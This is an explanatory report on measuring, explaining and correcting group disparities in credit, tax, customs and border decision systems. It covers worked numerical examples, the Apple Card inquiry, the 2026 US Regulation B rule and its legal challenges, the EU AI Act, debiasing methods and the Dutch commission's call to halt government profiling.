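A lender that doesn't know whether refused applicants would have repaid can still calculate the lowest and highest possible false positive rates. In this report's first invented example, the loan officers approved 400 of 500 applicants from group A, and 360 repaid. They approved 300 of 500 from group B, and 270 repaid. If none of the refused applicants would have repaid, the false positive rate is zero in both groups. If all of them would have, it is 22% in A (100 of 460) and 43% in B (200 of 470). Because these ranges overlap, the lender cannot tell from borrowers' repayment data alone which group had the higher rate of wrongful refusals.

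Random approvals, audits or inspections narrow these ranges. They can be a small share of the total. The IRS's random audits made up about 2% of its audits for 2014, according to Elzayn and colleagues. But the sample must include enough members of each group, and it cannot correct for what inspectors overlook.

### Rerunning the system to find the cause

After measuring a gap, the tester looks for its source by changing one part of the system at a time, keeping the number of people selected the same, and measuring the gap again.

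| Change | What it suggests if the gap shrinks |
|---|---|
| Predict another target, such as all unpaid tax | The original target caused part of the gap |
| Rank cases by true outcomes from a random sample | Prediction errors caused part of it |
| Remove or replace an input | The input was a proxy, or was less accurate for one group |
| Train only on randomly chosen cases | The earlier choice of cases skewed the records |

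The cut-off needs a separate test run, because changing it also changes how many people the system selects. A gap between groups that appears at only one cut-off needs a different remedy from a gap that appears at every cut-off.

These reruns come closest to showing a cause, but another proxy may replace an input the tester removes, and people may behave differently under a new system. The tester also needs the training data and permission to retrain the model. A buyer whose contract does not provide for this can measure a gap but may be unable to explain it.

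### The Apple Card inquiry

In November 2019 the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson wrote on Twitter that the Apple Card had given him 20 times his wife's credit limit, although they filed joint tax returns. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak replied that he had received ten times his wife's limit. Goldman Sachs, the bank that issued the card, was suspected of using a sexist algorithm, and the New York State Department of Financial Services opened an inquiry.

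The department obtained the bank's records and policies and spoke to people who had complained. It also used regression, a statistical method that adjusts for other differences between applicants, to analyze data from nearly 400,000 New Yorkers who had applied before the complaints became public. In March 2021 it reported that men and women with similar credit characteristics had received similar results, and that it had found no violation of fair-lending law.

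The bank could point to factors such as credit scores, debts and missed payments to explain the decisions that people had complained about. Many couples had assumed that sharing their finances entitled them to the same terms. But someone who is only an authorised user on a partner's credit card may have a much thinner credit file than the partner. The department did criticise the bank's customer service and the card's lack of transparency.

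Two spouses make a poor paired test because their files can differ in ways neither of them sees. The regression is much better evidence that the bank treated similar men and women alike, but it is weaker evidence about the inputs. If women are more often the authorised user, a model could give identical files the same limit and still give women lower limits on average.

### The 2026 US credit rule

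The federal effects test gave US lenders a strong reason to test their own models, but much of that reason disappeared on 21 July, when the rule in the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) took effect.

The CFPB bases its main argument on the wording of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact, relying heavily on the phrase "otherwise make unavailable", which refers to effects. The credit act has no such phrase and only forbids lenders to discriminate "on the basis of" race, sex and other traits. The bureau adds that the old effects test rested solely on congressional reports from the 1970s, which are not law. It also worries that lenders who fear liability will consider race when they design their policies, or avoid new methods that could widen access to credit.

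The bureau received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. Several objections took on its reading of the law directly:

- The Supreme Court also allowed disparate-impact claims under a section of the Fair Housing Act on property loans, whose wording is close to the credit act's and has no phrase about effects. The CFPB replies that a neighbouring exemption for appraisers showed what Congress meant, and that the credit act has nothing similar.
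- The credit act tells courts setting punitive damages to consider how far a violation was intentional, which implies that some are not. The CFPB replies that this may refer to degrees of intent.
- Congress rejected bills in 1995 and 1997 that would have limited the act to intentional discrimination.

Two federal appeals courts have found that the act covers disparate impact and two have assumed it does, but the Supreme Court has never decided the question. Opponents also argued that intent is very hard to prove when an automated model makes the decision. The examples in this report support that argument, since most of the faults were unintended. But the argument is about what the law should cover, and the CFPB answered that "policy cannot override the law".

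Some commenters asked the bureau to confirm that lenders may still estimate applicants' race to check their own decisions. They expected to need such checks because other laws still impose disparate-impact liability.

### The lawsuits and the laws that remain

Two advocacy groups, the National Fair Housing Alliance and Rise Economy, filed the May lawsuit with BLDS and SolasAI, two companies that help lenders comply with fair-lending law, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Consumer Advocacy Groups and Other Plaintiffs Challenge CFPB's Regulation B* (2026). The plaintiffs did not ask the judge to suspend the rule while the case proceeds. Consumer Finance Monitor expects the losing side to appeal and the case to reach the Supreme Court, whose conservative majority may well agree with the CFPB.

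The National Urban League and an association of community developers in Massachusetts filed the October suit. Rouzer reports that they also object to other parts of the rule, including new limits on credit programmes for disadvantaged groups.

The Federal Trade Commission has also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, according to Berry's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026). Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* reports that the regulator of national banks has removed disparate impact from its guidance and postponed fair-lending examinations.

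Borrowers can still bring disparate-impact claims over mortgages and other home loans under the Fair Housing Act, but for credit cards, car loans and personal loans they depend mainly on state law. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong laws. New York's regulator has reminded lenders that disparate impact may break state law, and Maryland wrote protection against discriminatory effects into its housing law in May 2026. *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* (Smith, 2026) reports that 14 state attorneys general issued guidance in September saying they would keep enforcing civil rights protections, including in lending.

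New Jersey's rule of December 2025 bears most directly on testing. Romero reports that state officials have said its provisions on automated decision tools apply to lending. The Mortgage Bankers Association, which sued in September, claims that a challenger can rely on national or census figures instead of the lender's own applicants and need not show that a gap is statistically meaningful. It also claims that in home lending, the lender must prove that no less discriminatory method would have served its purpose. If that reading is right, a lender would need to keep records of the alternatives it tested. The association argues that the rule pushes lenders towards decisions based on race, which federal law forbids. No court had ruled on these claims when the suit was reported.

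### The EU AI Act

The European Union regulates this testing through its AI Act of 2024. The Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those that detect financial fraud. It also classes as high-risk the systems that border and migration authorities use to assess the risks travellers pose, help examine visa applications or identify people at the border. Systems that verify travel documents are exempt, so the rules probably cover a watchlist search but may not cover a simple passport gate. Tax offices have more freedom, because a recital states that systems for their administrative proceedings do not count as high-risk law-enforcement tools.

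Under the EU AI Act, the developer of a high-risk system must examine its training and test data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, including feedback loops in which the system's outputs influence its future inputs. The developer must take steps to detect, prevent and reduce these biases, look for gaps in the data, document the system and make human oversight possible. Lenders and public bodies must assess the system's effect on people's fundamental rights before they first use it. The act does not specify whether to test for calibration or equal error rates, so the developer must justify its choice of measure.

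European testers, like American ones, lack group data, because EU privacy law restricts the use of sensitive information such as ethnic origin, religion and health. The AI Act lets developers of high-risk systems process such data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Developers must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must also restrict access, keep the data from other parties, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends. Sex and age are not among these restricted types of data, so testers can use them under the ordinary privacy rules.

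Under the 2024 text of the act, these duties were to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU's large existing border and visa databases had until the end of 2030 to comply. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the duties for credit and border systems to 2 December 2027 at the latest, and letting developers and users of other AI systems process sensitive data for bias checks too. A lender or agency planning its tests should therefore take its deadline from the current consolidated text.

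## How to correct a biased system, and when to withdraw it

The EU AI Act tells developers to reduce the biases they find but leaves the method to them. The right method depends on the fault:

| Fault | Remedy | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Badly chosen target | Predict what the organisation wants to know, such as all unpaid tax | Each check may cost more |
| Truncated data | Approve some would-be refusals at random and record who repays | More defaults |
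| Thin files | Add more accurate records, such as bank-account data | New inputs may act as proxies |
| Labels that record past suspicion | Discard them, or have a second official recheck the cases without seeing the first result | Fewer records, or more work |
| Feedback loop | Choose a fixed share of checks at random in every round | Some known kinds of fraud go uncaught |

Correcting one source of bias may leave another in place. Random audits improve the labels, but they can't make overclaimed credit the right thing to predict. The IRS had a random sample of audits every year, yet even a rule that predicted overclaimed credits perfectly would have picked Black claimants for audit at nearly twice the rate of others.

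Builders also need to give random checks extra weight when they retrain the model. In the earlier customs example, the service made 450 targeted searches and picked 50 more at random from the remaining 9,550 shipments, so each random search represents 191 shipments (9,550 / 50). If the builders count every search once, the targeted ones make up 90% of the training data and the model still learns mainly from shipments it had already flagged.

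### Deleting race or nationality

Deleting a sensitive input helps when that input causes the harm directly. The Dutch childcare benefits model gave foreign nationals extra risk points, and deleting the nationality input removed them. Deleting a fixed rule, such as Earnest's rejection of applicants without a green card, helps in the same way.

Deleting people's group from the records is seldom enough to correct a biased system, because other inputs usually carry some of the same information. In the postcode example, the lender had deleted the group from its records and still approved 90% of group A and 10% of group B.

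An organisation that deletes group membership from all its files can no longer test for a gap between groups. It is safer to keep that information in a separate file that testers can open but the model can't use.

### Reweighting the training records

Reweighting makes some past cases count more and others less, so that group and outcome are no longer linked in the training data. Each case's weight is the number of cases with the same group and outcome that would be expected if there were no link, divided by the actual number.

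In the postcode example, the officers approved 400 of 500 applicants from group A and 300 of 500 from group B, an overall approval rate of 70%. If approval had been unrelated to group, they would have approved 350 from each.

| | Weight if approved | Weight if refused |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 350 / 400 = 0.875 | 150 / 100 = 1.5 |
| Group B | 350 / 300 = 1.17 | 150 / 200 = 0.75 |

The builders then retrain the model on the weighted records. Postcode 1's 40 approvals from A and 270 from B now count as 35 and 315, or 350 out of 500. This raises its approval rate from 62% to 70%. Postcode 2's rate falls from 78% to 70%, so the model no longer scores one postcode above the other.

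This method works well here because the two groups repay equally and only the officers' decisions differed. If the labels were accurate and group B did default more often, the same method would miscalibrate the model's scores, making them underestimate the risk in B and overestimate it in A.

### Training the scores to hide the group

In adversarial debiasing, the builders train two models against each other:

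1. The first model scores the applicants.
2. The second, called the adversary, tries to guess each applicant's group from the score alone.
3. The training program adjusts the first model to predict the labels better and to make the adversary guess worse.
4. The adversary trains again on the new scores, and the cycle repeats until it does little better than chance.

In step 3, the program minimises the prediction error minus λ times the adversary's error, where λ is a value the builders choose. If λ is zero, the adversary has no effect on the model. A higher λ hides the group better but makes the predictions less accurate.

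In the postcode example, an adversary would predict "group B" for every score of 62% and "group A" for every score of 78%, and would be right nine times in ten. The first model can prevent this only by bringing the two scores together. In a real system with many inputs, the model can instead give more weight to inputs that predict repayment without revealing the group.

The method protects only the groups the builders named, and a stronger adversary might succeed where the first one failed. The experiment on Gemma described earlier suggests that later training could also bring a hidden gap back.

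### Changing decisions near the cut-off

The third correction changes the lender's decisions without changing the model. The lender picks a narrow band around the cut-off, where the model is least sure, and favours the disadvantaged group inside it. Suppose the band holds 40 applicants from each group, with 20 of each 40 just above the cut-off. The lender approves all 40 from B and refuses all 40 from A. Approvals rise from 300 to 320 in B and fall from 400 to 380 in A, which raises the disparate-impact ratio from 0.75 to 0.84.

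The lender loses little money, because everyone in the band carries a similar risk. But it has refused 40 people from group A whom it would have approved if they had belonged to group B, and 20 of them would have got a loan without the correction.

### A test on 20,000 loan applications

Alcarva (2026), in *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, tested all three corrections on 20,000 applications to a digital lender in Southern Europe. Of these customers, 15.2% defaulted within twelve months. Alcarva measured accuracy by the AUC (area under the curve), labelled "correct ranking" in earlier tables. This is the chance that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random person who repaid.

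| Model | AUC | Disparate-impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 73.4% | 0.67 |
| Neural network | 79.2% | 0.58 |
| With reweighting | 1.1 points lower than before | 0.85 |
| With adversarial debiasing | 76.5% | 0.84 |

Alcarva defines the disadvantaged group by ethnic and socio-economic background. None of the uncorrected models used sensitive traits as inputs, yet logistic regression approved reliable applicants from this group 16.5 percentage points less often than other reliable applicants. The neural network was more accurate but had a wider gap in approvals.

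Alcarva concludes that fairness reduces accuracy less than many people assume. In the earlier test on Monedo's random loans, a gain of 1.9 points of AUC came with 18 fewer bad borrowers per 1,000 loans. At that rate, a loss of 1.1 points would mean about 10 more bad borrowers per 1,000. This estimate is rough because it applies one lender's results to another, and Monedo's customers defaulted far more often.

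This result may not generalise because the records are probably truncated, so the true cost among all applicants could be higher or lower. A ratio of 0.85 also doesn't show whether the additional borrowers could afford their loans.

Blattner and Nelson, however, found that reweighting barely narrowed the accuracy gap for minority mortgage applicants. The two results are compatible because reweighting can move approvals from one group to another but can't add information to a credit file with little history.

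Correcting a lending system so that it approves groups at equal rates can also leave a disadvantaged group worse off, as Liu, Dean and colleagues showed with a mathematical model in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018). In their simulation, a borrower's credit score rises by 75 points after a repaid loan and falls by 150 after a default. If 40% of the extra borrowers default, their scores fall by an average of 15 points (0.6 × 75 − 0.4 × 150 = −15), and the group would look riskier to the next lender. The extra loans raise the group's average score only if fewer than a third of these borrowers default.

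European financial rules contain the same tension. ACPR (2026), the French supervisor of banks and insurers, notes that customer-protection rules often protect people by having firms refuse to lend or sell to them, while the AI Act puts more weight on the risk of excluding them.

### Searching for an equally accurate model

Many models can predict almost equally well from the same records. A lender can therefore train a few hundred versions with different inputs and settings, keep those whose accuracy is close to the best, and choose the one with the smallest gap between groups. Elzayn and colleagues did a simple version of this by dropping six inputs from their tax model, which narrowed its racial gap.

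Searching many models for the one with the smallest gap can make a model look fairer than it is. Suppose 200 models all have a true gap of 8 points, and a test typically misses the true figure by about 1 point. If the errors are independent, the smallest measured gap will be a little over 5 points. The builders should therefore test the chosen model again on records they didn't use to choose it.

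### The legal objection to using group data

All these methods require knowing or estimating people's group, but they use it at different times. A lender that changes decisions near the cut-off considers each applicant's group when it decides. Considering race or sex at that point is what US credit law most plainly forbids. Reweighting and adversarial training use the group only to train the model, so the finished model does not take it as an input.

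An opponent can still object that the builders designed the model to favour a group. This is a real risk under the 2026 US credit rule, which depends on the designer's intention. The Supreme Court took a similar view of an employer in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven had thrown out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because too few Black candidates had scored well enough. The court held that this was itself discrimination, because the city lacked strong evidence that using the results would have made it liable for disparate impact.

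Searching equally accurate models for the least biased one seems the easiest method to defend. The lender has no business reason to prefer a more biased model, and if it searches before launch, nobody loses a decision already made in their favour. The firefighters, by contrast, had already sat their exam. No case discussed here settles whether a court would accept that distinction in lending.

### When to withdraw a system

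Some systems are too flawed to be worth correcting. The Dutch probation service used a tool called OxRec about 44,000 times a year to estimate whether offenders would commit another crime. In February 2026 the justice inspectorate reported that the tool had software errors, badly outdated figures and data from a different population than the one it was used on. It also used inputs that could act as proxies for a migrant background, and the service had not shown that using them was justified. The service had received warnings about discrimination in 2020 but had taken no concrete action. It stopped using OxRec immediately after the inspectorate's report.

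The case appears in the Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme's *Principes voor profilering* (2026), which goes much further. The Dutch government set up this State Commission against Discrimination and Racism partly because of the childcare benefits scandal. On 7 May 2026, the commission called for an end to all current and planned data-driven profiling by government. It proposes that agencies check people at random or check everyone instead.

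NL Times' *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt* (2026) describes the recommended halt as temporary. The commission's report sets no end date but lists conditions for any return to profiling. An agency would have to show beforehand that its profile is necessary, proportionate and free of discriminatory effects. A central regulator would also have to examine the combined effect of all agencies' profiles.

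The commission's case rests on more than inaccurate models:

- **Discrimination keeps recurring.** Agencies must design their own safeguards, and the benefits scandal, the student-grant checks and OxRec show that they often fail to.
- **The same people face several checks.** Each agency judges only its own profile. Suppose five agencies each check 2% of people a year. If they choose at random, about 8 people in 100,000 face three or more checks. If all five profiles pick out the same people, 2,000 in 100,000 face five.
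- **Outsiders can't see enough.** People often don't know that an agency has profiled them. By late March 2026, agencies had classed only 38 of the 1,392 algorithms in the public register as high-risk.
- **Agencies rarely prove that profiling works.** It might even weaken compliance, if people who don't fit the profile expect no checks and take more risks.

The State Commission also doubts that technical corrections are enough. It cites research for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights in which Eindhoven University of Technology concluded that quantitative methods alone cannot establish or correct discrimination.

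### How the Dutch government and parliament responded

The commission repeated its call in its final report of 8 June, according to Advalvas' *‘Stop met DUO-achtige opsporing van fraude’* (2026). Two days later, the Socialist member Beckerman asked the government to carry out the recommendations on profiling (*Motie van het lid Beckerman*, 2026). In the debate, the interior minister, Pieter Heerma, called the motion premature. He said the cabinet took the warnings extremely seriously and was already acting on the risks, but that it was too early to promise to adopt every recommendation (Tweede Kamer, *Discriminatie, racisme en mensenrechten*).

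The lower house rejected the motion on 16 June, with only six parties in favour. It adopted a milder motion, which asks the government to get as many agencies as possible to use a voluntary discrimination test (Tweede Kamer, *Stemmingen moties Discriminatie, racisme en mensenrechten*, 2026). A proposal to make such tests compulsory failed.

Heerma told the Senate in a letter on 10 July that the cabinet would answer the profiling report together with the final report (*Brief van de minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties*, 2026). A Senate committee questioned former members of the commission in September, according to Eerste Kamer's *Gesprek over tegengaan discriminatie en racisme* (2026). In mid-October the cabinet was still planning its answer, according to the minister's progress letter, Ministerie van BZK's *Voortgangsbrief discriminatie en racisme oktober 2026* (2026).

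### What random checks would miss

One objection to random checks is that they find fewer errors. Suppose 2% of 100,000 benefit claims contain an error, and an agency can check 5,000. If 10% of the claims selected by its profile contain errors, the agency finds 500. If it selects claims at random, it finds about 100. To find 500 at random, it would have to check 25,000 claims. It would then investigate 24,500 people whose claims were correct, compared with 4,500 when using the profile.

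Checking everyone is a good option when a computer can compare each claim with a reliable register, but it takes a lot of staff time when an official must read documents. At one hour per household, checking the 583,000 households that receive Dutch childcare benefit would occupy more than 360 officials for a full year.

Sennay Ghebreab, who co-chaired the subcommittee behind the report, disputes that random sampling would weaken detection. In an interview with the University of Amsterdam, Ghebreab said that research finds it "just as effective, if not more effective". The report makes a weaker claim, mainly that agencies have not proved random sampling to be less effective.

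The report cites a 2010 article on profiling terrorists by the computer scientist William Press. Its argument is correct but depends on checking the same people repeatedly. In a group of 100 travellers, for example, one is a terrorist. Twenty of them each have a 4% chance of being the terrorist, and the other 80 each have a 0.25% chance. Guards pick one person at a time to check and keep no record of whom they have cleared.

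If each person's chance of being drawn equals their risk, a terrorist in the first group is found after 25 draws on average and one in the second after 400. The overall average is 0.8 × 25 + 0.2 × 400, or 100 draws. Drawing everyone with equal chance also takes 100, because the advantage of profiling is lost to rechecking innocent people. Press's best strategy is between these two: it draws people in proportion to the square root of their risk, and takes 64 draws on average here.

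A benefits office keeps a record of which claims it has checked. If the guards in Press's model also kept track of whom they had checked, and started with the riskiest people, they would need about 20 checks on average, compared with about 50 in random order. Press's result therefore only weakly supports random checks on tax returns or benefit claims.

Searching a random 10% of shipments should bring in about 10% of the extra tax that searching all of them would. In customs simulations by Kim and colleagues, searching the shipments with the highest scores instead brought in six to eight times as much in two countries, but only about one and a half times as much in a third, where trade had changed. So profiling can find far more than random searches, but an agency can't assume that its own profile does. It could tell whether the profile is worth keeping by also searching a fixed share of shipments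 at random.

Random selection also wouldn't have prevented most of the financial damage in the benefits scandal, because the harsh recovery rules applied no matter how a family's file had reached an official.

### Whether people choose more fairly

The evidence gives little reason to expect fairer selection when an agency withdraws a model and lets officials pick cases again. The 2002 study of loan underwriting mentioned at the start found smaller racial disparities with automation.

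In *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access*, Howell, Kuchler and colleagues (2024) found something similar in the US government's pandemic loans to small firms. Lenders bore no credit risk, so they had little financial reason to avoid any group. Black-owned firms got these loans mainly from automated online lenders, especially in areas with more racial hostility. When traditional banks automated their processing, their lending to Black-owned firms rose, partly because automation removed prejudice and partly because it made small loans worthwhile.

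Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues compared New York judges' bail decisions with a model's in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018). They estimated that following the model could cut crime, which they defined mainly as failure to appear in court, by up to 24.7% without changing the number of defendants jailed, while also reducing racial disparities. This was a simulation, and judges who saw the model's advice might not have followed it.

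The tax evidence suggests the opposite. The IRS's software picked most of the letter audits, where the racial gap was wide, while staff may have helped choose the face-to-face audits, where the rates were roughly equal. But the two kinds of audit cover different taxpayers, so they don't provide a fair comparison of people and software. In the Netherlands, officials, not the model, searched for every Ghanaian applicant.

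These studies compare people with particular models, and a model trained on prejudiced decisions could do worse than the people it replaced. But a model is easier to examine, because a tester can run it twice on the same file with one fact changed. That is hard to do with an official who remembers the first file.

The State Commission does not propose that officials go back to choosing whom to check on a hunch. Random selection takes that choice away from them, but they still judge each file. An agency that adopts random checks should compare how often officials find fault in each group, and have a second official recheck some files without knowing the first result. If a gap between groups disappears in the second check, the first officials' judgement probably caused it.
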